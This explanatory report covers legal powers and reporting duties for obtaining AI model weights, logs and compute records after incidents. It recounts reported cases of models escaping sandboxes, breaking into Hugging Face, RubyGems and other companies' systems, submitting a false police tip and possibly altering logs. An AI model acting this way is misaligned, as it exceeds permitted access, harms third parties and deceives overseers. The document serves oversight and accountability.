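# Legal powers to compel rapid access to AI model weights, logs and compute records

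## The evidence, who holds it and what kinds of legal power reach it

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the same definition. Most of the information about such an event is stored on computers that private companies own or rent. A public authority investigating it, such as a regulator or a police force, needs either the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

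Some of these powers, like the subpoena and the search warrant, are old and apply to any business. Others are new. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission and its AI Office powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) in the EU, wherever those companies have their headquarters. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing. An investigator may get the evidence within hours or wait months, depending on which records matter, who holds them and which powers apply to that holder.

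### A disputed claim

In an invented case, someone logs in to a freight company's booking system on a Tuesday night with a stolen password and deletes six weeks of orders. The company traces the connection to servers that an AI developer rents from a cloud provider. On Thursday an anonymous poster claims that one of the developer's unreleased models did it, unprompted, during a test. On Friday the developer states in a one-page summary that its engineers have looked into the incident, that a contractor was running a script, that no model acted by itself, and that the activity has stopped.

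An outsider can't tell whether all of that is true, because the page contains conclusions without the records behind them, and the developer chose which records to check. If any of it is false, the developer might be lying, but perhaps more likely, its engineers searched the logs of the public product and never looked at the research cluster where the test ran.

A company's leaders may honestly not know what happened. OpenAI's technical report on its models' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, describes two alerts in the preceding weeks. Responders investigated both, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognize the significance of the models leaving messages for one another. A sincere statement from those leaders in the first week of July would not have conveyed that significance. OpenAI's first public account of the intrusion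 also left gaps. A think-tank commentary, AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, asked when the company first knew, which of the two companies had spotted the intrusion, how long the models had been loose and who else they had targeted.

The dispute in the freight case is about four questions: whether the event happened as described, which model (if any) carried it out, whether a person was directing the model, and whether the model is still running.

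### What each kind of record can settle

Logs are the natural place to start on the first question. They record what a model received, what it produced, which actions it took and who logged in to which system. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs for every component, including the filters and the code connecting the model to other systems, with timestamps and session identifiers. The freight company's own access log shows a login at a certain second. If the developer's logs show a connection leaving its servers at the same second, the event is no longer in doubt. Matching the times can be difficult in practice. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, warns that agents often run across many machines at once and that the clocks on those machines disagree.

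An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps. An agent transcript is the part of the log that covers one agent's run. It contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, and each use of a tool with its result, and it's the best evidence of whether a person was in charge. The developer's summary is roughly right if the transcript opens with the contractor's order to delete the bookings, but the anonymous post is right if it opens with a harmless test exercise and the model introduces the deletion at step 212 without being told to.

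Pustozerova and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum. Near one end, a person presses "approve" on an agent's code, and at the other, an agent runs continuously without any human check. They distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent had during the event, and they want the record to show whose identity and permissions the agent used at each step.

Transcripts have two weaknesses as evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. An agent, or an attacker who has taken control of one, may also alter the logs to hide what it did, so Pustozerova and colleagues want the full record in a tamper-proof format.

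Monitoring alerts are automatic flags that software raises when a model does something suspicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. An investigator would care most about the time on the alert, since the company had reason to know about the activity from that moment. Alerts that continue past Friday would also contradict the claim that the activity has stopped.

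To find out which model was responsible, an investigator can begin with the version label in the logs, but the label is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it. A stronger test uses the model's weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it behaves. With the weights, the investigator can run the model on the same inputs and see whether it does the same thing. Ezell and colleagues note that this requires the same model version and software environment, as well as the complete inputs. If the developer has trained the model further since Tuesday, the investigator needs a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, instead of the current weights. Even then, a failed attempt proves little, because models usually pick their outputs partly at random, and one that deleted the orders once might not do it again in fifty tries.

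Training-run records cover the data, human feedback and training methods used to make a model, and the date of each version. They establish which models existed on the Tuesday and may help explain the behaviour, though not always. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records but could only hypothesise that several changes which looked good separately had combined badly.

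Compute records show who used which chips, when and for how long. They don't contain the text the model produced, so they can't reveal what it was trying to do. They can help establish whether something is still running, and they often come from a company other than the developer, which makes them a useful check on the developer's account.

### Who holds what

The developer holds nearly all the evidence, including weights, checkpoints, training records, alerts and usually the transcripts. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers also have poor incentives to share some of what they find. For an unreleased model, the developer may be the only source of most of this evidence, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype.

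The cloud provider has the compute records. It may also have the physical disks that hold the developer's weights and logs, but if the developer controls the encryption keys, a copy of a disk is useless without them. Sometimes a separate company operates the data centre, and it knows which machines are in which rack, how much power they draw and who entered the building.

A business customer that builds a model into its own product has the instructions it gave the model, and often the users' prompts and the records of the tools it connected. The customer's copy can be the only one, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers agreements under which the developer stores no inputs or outputs by default, according to Ezell and colleagues. Outside testers also hold evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations during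 tests. Those tests were run with an outside partner called Irregular, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.

The victim has its own access logs and whatever the intruder left behind, which usually show that something happened but seldom why. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. An outsider can learn what the flaw did from the public advisories. To work out why Copilot complied, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences, and Microsoft holds most of that.

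### Six kinds of legal power

The distinction between these powers that matters most for speed is whether they are self-executing. Refusing a demand made under a self-executing power is itself punishable, and the authority doesn't have to ask a court to enforce the demand first. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, filed in a Supreme Court case about a New Jersey subpoena, explains that a demand is non-self-executing if the recipient faces no penalty for refusing until a court orders it to comply.

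The table runs from the least intrusive power to the most.

| Power | What it does | Who issues it | Judge needed first? | Self-executing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Obliges a company to tell an authority about an incident, unasked | The legislature, by statute | No | Yes: missing the deadline is the breach |
| Preservation order | Obliges the holder to keep existing data, without handing it over | Police, a prosecutor, a regulator or a court, depending on the law | Often not | Varies |
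| Information request | Demands documents or written answers | A regulator, such as the European Commission | No | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
| Administrative subpoena | Demands documents, objects or testimony | A government agency | No | Usually not, in the United States |
| Inspection or model access | Lets officials or their experts examine premises, systems or the model | A regulator | Not for model access under the EU AI Act; often for entering premises against the owner's will | Yes, for model access under the EU AI Act |
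| Search warrant | Lets officers enter, search and take | A judge, at the request of police or prosecutors | Yes | Yes: officers carry it out themselves |

A reporting duty makes the company give its own account, so it has the same weakness as the Friday summary, except that lying in the report may be an offence. A preservation order stops routine deletion from destroying the evidence while lawyers argue, but it doesn't require the company to hand anything over.

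Information requests and administrative subpoenas look similar on paper, but they differ in what happens when a company refuses. Stan reported that in the EU, refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the request as the first in a series of escalating powers, followed by evaluation of the model and finally orders to restrict or withdraw it.

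A US agency usually has to go to court to enforce a demand for evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, uses a form of administrative subpoena called a civil investigative demand. The recipient can petition the agency's commissioners to narrow or cancel it, and if the recipient doesn't comply, the agency may ask a federal district court to enforce it (FTC, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012) counted more than 300 instances in which federal agencies held subpoena power, and found that in most of them the agency ultimately relies on the courts for enforcement. An agency does not ordinarily need probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe that a crime has occurred or that evidence of one is in a particular place) to issue a subpoena. Federal prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas,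 which also need no probable cause and depend on a court for enforcement. In rare cases, a grand jury subpoena demands delivery "forthwith".

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an access decision can cover not only documents but also weights, source code and the servers that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider still has to grant that access, because a fine can punish a refusal but can't itself provide access.

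Of the six powers, only the warrant works entirely without the company's consent. The Congressional Research Service explains that a subpoena's recipient must gather the material and can usually contest the demand before complying, whereas officers with a warrant may enter and seize material by force, and the target can object only afterwards. The warrant is therefore the fastest of the six once issued, but probably the hardest to get, because it requires a judge's approval, probable cause and a suspected crime. In the freight case, the stolen password may well be enough to get one, but the anonymous post alone would not be. If it emerges that no person directed the model, prosecutors may struggle to say who committed the crime, since offences of this kind generally require intent.

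### Five intervals

"Rapid" is too vague to measure, so it helps to break the time between an event and an answer into five intervals:

1. Event to detection: how long before anyone notices.
2. Detection to notice: how long before the investigating authority hears of it.
3. Notice to demand: how long the authority takes to choose a power and issue the paper.
4. Demand to delivery: how long the holder takes to hand over the evidence or open the system, including any fight in court.
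5. Delivery to usable finding: how long before the authority can answer one of the four questions well enough to act.

A reporting duty shortens the second interval. Information requests, subpoenas, access decisions and warrants mostly determine the length of the third and fourth. None of the six powers does much to shorten the first, which can be long. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI dates the start of the relevant activity to 8 July 2026 and the break-in to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. An authority that learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July would have received the records 13 days after the activity began, even if it got all of them within an hour.

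The fifth interval is the easiest to forget, because the legal work is formally over by then. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases of models reaching the open internet. Anthropic had its own search tools and staff who knew what the file names meant. An agency that received the same archive would first have to work out how to read it.

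## Learning of an incident: reporting duties and their deadlines

An authority can't demand the records of an incident it doesn't know about. Sometimes it learns of one from the victim, or from an outsider who works out what happened. Otherwise it depends on the developer to report the incident, and four laws require developers to do so. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has required reports about the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, although the European Commission could not punish a failure to report until August 2026. The fixed deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and all of them start when the developer learns of the incident, however long ago it happened.

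### California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Outsiders often can't tell whom that covers, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, partly to make them easier for outsiders to check.

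A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
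4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault; or evading the control of its developer or user.

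A developer that learns such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer works out which authority is appropriate, and it need not be the OES.

SB 53's 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on Monday and by Tuesday is inside a hospital's network, where it could switch off ventilators. Nobody has died or been injured yet, so the loss of control doesn't qualify. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes, the developer has no 24-hour duty under SB 53. This follows from the wording, though the drafters almost certainly didn't intend it and a court might read the rule more broadly.

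The OES must review developers' incident reports. It must also accept incident reports from the public, but it may choose whether to review them. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider can't check whether a company has filed one. The OES will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

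Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold above which a developer counts as "large". Frontier developers below that threshold have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

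### New York and Illinois

New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420 Definitions* shows. It also kept the 24-hour rule, with the same gap. It mainly changed the ordinary deadline and the event that triggers it.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. In California, a company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its lawyers have finished deciding whether the event qualifies. New York's reasonable-belief test makes such a delay harder to justify because it depends on what the company knew and when. But the New York section joins its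 two tests with "or" and has no rule for cases where they produce different dates, so a slow company will probably point to the later one.

Illinois closed that loophole in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), under which the 72 hours run only from the facts that support a reasonable belief. The report goes simultaneously to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In New York, it goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which must then consider passing it to the attorney general.

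In both states, only large frontier developers face these penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427 Violations* (2026) adds that the New York statute gives private parties no right to sue, and Illinois has the same exclusion.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A public chatbot easily meets that test, but an unreleased research prototype that engineers in California train and run in a Texas data centre may not.

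The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, says that coverage for released models extends to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which it takes to mean effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

New York also requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the new office, DIGIT. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the company's names and addresses, its significant owners, and three contacts. The main contact must be responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT "or other governmental entities". The company must renew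 the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. Failing to file, or leaving false information uncorrected, costs $1,000 a day.

DIGIT will publish the list of registered companies without the contact details. Illinois has nearly the same system, with yearly renewal. Registration could save an investigator a day of finding out whether the company accepts that it is a large frontier developer and who there handles official questions, but it won't show what happened in an incident. The statute also doesn't require the contact person to be available at night.

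All three states let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state has formally designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a designated federal rule could leave the OES with no reports.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

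The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3, is broader than the American one. It covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. The maximum fine is also much larger. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million.

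The Act requires companies to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines of two, five, ten or 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, "save in exceptional circumstances". The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Companies that haven't signed are bound only by the Act's wording. The Commission has also published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

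| Law | What the developer must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT |
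| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering the risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
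| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of weights | As above | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | As above | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | As above | 15 days | As above |

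A signatory has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disabled power grid, presumably because the drafters considered which harms could still be spreading.

The code's reporting duty applies when a model is involved, even indirectly, or is reasonably suspected of having caused the harm. This would matter in the freight case, where the developer blamed a contractor's script. If the script called one of the developer's models, that model was involved, no matter who was directing it. Under the state laws, by contrast, a cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

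The five-day category is open to challenge because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing definitions in the code. A signatory could therefore argue that a break-in that harmed no person, infrastructure, legal right or property was not a serious incident. The counterargument is that the code expressly lists cyberattacks, and its drafters would not have set a deadline for a report that no one has to make. That seems the better argument, but a company facing a large fine would probably try the first.

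Article 73 of the Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety. If a hospital's triage software fails because of the model inside it, the software company may have to report the failure under Article 73, and the model's developer may also have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55.

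### How little a report must contain

New York's reporting form will include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. California's form includes the same four items. Illinois requires the first three.

A developer could meet New York's reporting requirements in about 30 words: "On 14 March, during internal use, we lost control of a frontier model operating laboratory equipment, and a technician suffered burns. This qualifies as loss of control causing bodily injury." An official reading this wouldn't learn which model was responsible, what it had been told to do, whether it was still running or where the logs were. If the developer learns more the next day, it "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to.

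European reports contain much more. The code lists nine items, and the first report must cover seven: the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, a description of the available material on the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The description of available material may be the most useful to an investigator because it is a rough list of the evidence. Officials who learn from it that 40 agent transcripts exist, for example, can request them.

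The company can provide the remaining two items later. These are an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any related pattern found in monitoring. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the final deadline depends largely on the company's own progress. The AI Office might wait months for a full explanation, which would be the company's own account, given to the best of its knowledge and redacted where other EU laws require it.

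A report under any of the four laws notifies the authority of an incident but doesn't entitle it to see logs or copy weight files. That requires a separate power, which SB 53 doesn't give the OES.

Developers do have some reason to be truthful. California, New York and Illinois forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the developer in the freight case, whose engineers searched the wrong logs, might well not have violated it.

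### Would the 2026 incidents have triggered a report?

The incidents of 2026 are a useful test of these definitions. One column covers California, New York and Illinois because their definitions match on every relevant point, although the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

| Incident | Event | Developer's detection | Disclosure | State definitions met? | EU duty triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
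| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | May; RubyGems announced an attack on 12 May | Unclear | 11 September, by outside researchers | Probably not | Disputed; OpenAI filed no formal report |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 19 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | Doubtful | Yes; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | During earlier tests | In a review of past test runs | July | Probably not | Probably |
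| Google's Gemini and three companies | During a test, date unclear | Unclear | 18 September | Probably not | Probably |
| Anthropic's Claude and the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | 9 October | No | Probably not |

SB 53 quite possibly didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, which Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes as apparently the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so only the deception definition could apply. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and left messages for one another. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could say that the models were trying to complete the test and weren't deceiving anyone at OpenAI.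 An official would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law required the incident to be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The paper warns that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable.

A deadline that runs from detection can expire well after an incident has ended. If the clock started with OpenAI's detection on 19 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 22 July, the code's five-day deadline on 24 July and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. But the break-in had ended on 13 July, so even the 72-hour deadline would have let OpenAI wait until nine days after that to report it.

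### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages. RubyGems froze new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

For four months nobody publicly connected the attack with an AI developer. On 11 September three outside researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Willison (2026) summarised their findings in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names, author fields or email addresses. They also fetched files using tricks that OpenAI's agents had used on a group of disused wikis, an episode OpenAI had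 already acknowledged. Some tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems didn't fix until two months later, and it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had done so to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. This was 122 days after Mensfeld's announcement.

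According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible for the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations and thinks both are bad. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion, or it may have known and chosen not to get in touch. The EU reporting deadline would have started to run only if OpenAI knew. In that case, if the incident was serious enough to report, OpenAI missed the deadline by months. A regulator would need OpenAI's logs and internal messages to establish whether it knew, so enforcing a reporting duty can require access that a report doesn't provide.

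Ignorance is a weaker excuse for OpenAI because it signed the code, and signatories agree to look for incidents in outside sources, including media reports and social media posts. Mensfeld posted publicly about an attack whose packages carried OpenAI's initials. A company checking such posts against its own logs had a fair chance of finding the connection in May.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also hadn't reported a separate incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to qualify. Soares, however, says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident.

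If the errands were as harmless as OpenAI says, it's easy to see how a lawyer would conclude that nothing reportable had happened. That conclusion is harder to accept given the four-day freeze, the 500 files and the attempted theft of keys. But even an attack on this scale isn't clearly "serious harm to property", so there is still room to argue over whether a cybersecurity breach is enough by itself.

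### Tests that reached real companies

On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model found information online and guessed login credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins in July, also involving three organisations.

None of the state definitions fits these cases well. Neither company's account mentions an injury, and it is hard to argue that a model deceived its developer if it believed it had permission. The European code fits better, because unauthorised entry into three companies' systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

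It is less certain whether European law covers a model that is still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He points out that the Act is product legislation, which depends on concepts such as placing something on the market. The Commission holds that providers' obligations last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The code likewise commits signatories to reporting throughout the model's life. The doubt matters most for a prototype like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, and much less when the model being tested is already on sale.

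### A false tip, and the problem of near misses

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident about two months later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

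The tip falls outside the state laws by almost every test. It injured nobody. The fourth definition covers only deception of the developer, and any deception here was aimed at the police. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may not have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. In Europe, a tip that the police discarded would hardly qualify as serious harm.

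If a detective had believed it, police might have questioned an innocent person about a murder. The EU code calls this a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have to mention near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident that did happen. Under the state laws, a near miss alone triggers a report only if it meets the deception definition.

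If companies must report only incidents that cause actual harm, what gets reported depends partly on luck. A model that breaks out and damages nothing may have shown the same ability as one that breaks out and hurts someone, and its logs are just as worth reading. A harm threshold would still keep reports manageable, because AI agents constantly do unexpected things and an emergency office that received a report of each one would struggle to find the important ones. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

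The state laws provide a partial substitute. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A near miss might appear in one of these summaries if the company assessed it and considered it relevant, but some of the logs could be three months old by then.

Victims and employees can also alert an authority. Victims can use the states' public reporting channels, although in May RubyGems could not have named the developer responsible. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the transparency rules. An engineer without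 those responsibilities who saw the strange log entries would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

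## Keeping logs and weights from being deleted

Logs can be deleted before an authority hears of an incident. Nobody publicly connected the RubyGems attack with OpenAI's agents until four months after it. If OpenAI had kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, its usual period for business customers' data, they would have been deleted about three months before the connection became public.

An investigator therefore normally starts by demanding that the company stop deleting data. This is easier to ask for than copies, because the investigator doesn't yet have to know which records matter.

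### How long records last

OpenAI's *Your data* and *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) give its retention periods. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models* give the periods for Claude. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, Azure. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer the retention period for Azure in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. In the table, an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

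| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers (OpenAI) | Conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | Conversations | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention (OpenAI) | No prompts or responses | Not applicable |
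| Claude for consumers (Anthropic) | Conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models (Anthropic) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models (Anthropic) | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days, with temporary exemptions for some customers |
| Azure OpenAI, as of February 2025 (Singh) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or not at all for approved customers |

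OpenAI and Anthropic both keep data longer where the law requires it, so a valid legal demand overrides their usual deletion schedules. But the demand has to arrive before the data is deleted, and it can't cover data that the company never stored.

Zero data retention is therefore a bigger obstacle than a short deletion period, and in August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had started to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models because some attacks are visible only across many requests, though it expected customers to dislike the policy. OpenAI instead previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting any OpenAI employee read them. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, according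 to its announcement, which is reproduced in *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the monitoring logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. An investigator would have to send the preservation demand to the customer. That is probably easy if the customer is a bank whose password someone stole. But if the customer's own employee directed the attack, the people who control the logs may have a reason to delete them.

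All of these policies concern customers' data. The logs that matter most in the freight case are from the developer's own tests. Developers keep such logs for as long as their internal rules allow, and outsiders seldom know those rules.

Engineers delete checkpoints because they take up so much storage. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, and a checkpoint from which engineers can resume training is several times larger. Engineers who save one every few hours often overwrite the older ones. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. That promise probably does not cover a checkpoint that ran for only one afternoon in a test.

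### Laws that require logs in advance

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, meaning finished products for sensitive uses, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

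The Act has no comparable rule for general-purpose models. Their providers must maintain technical documentation, but the Act sets no minimum period for keeping transcripts, alerts or checkpoints, whether from public or internal use. Companies that signed the Code of Practice agree to keep information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but this protects records only after someone has noticed the incident. If a hospital's triage software runs on a general-purpose model, the hospital's logs might last six months while the developer's record of the same exchange lasts 30 days.

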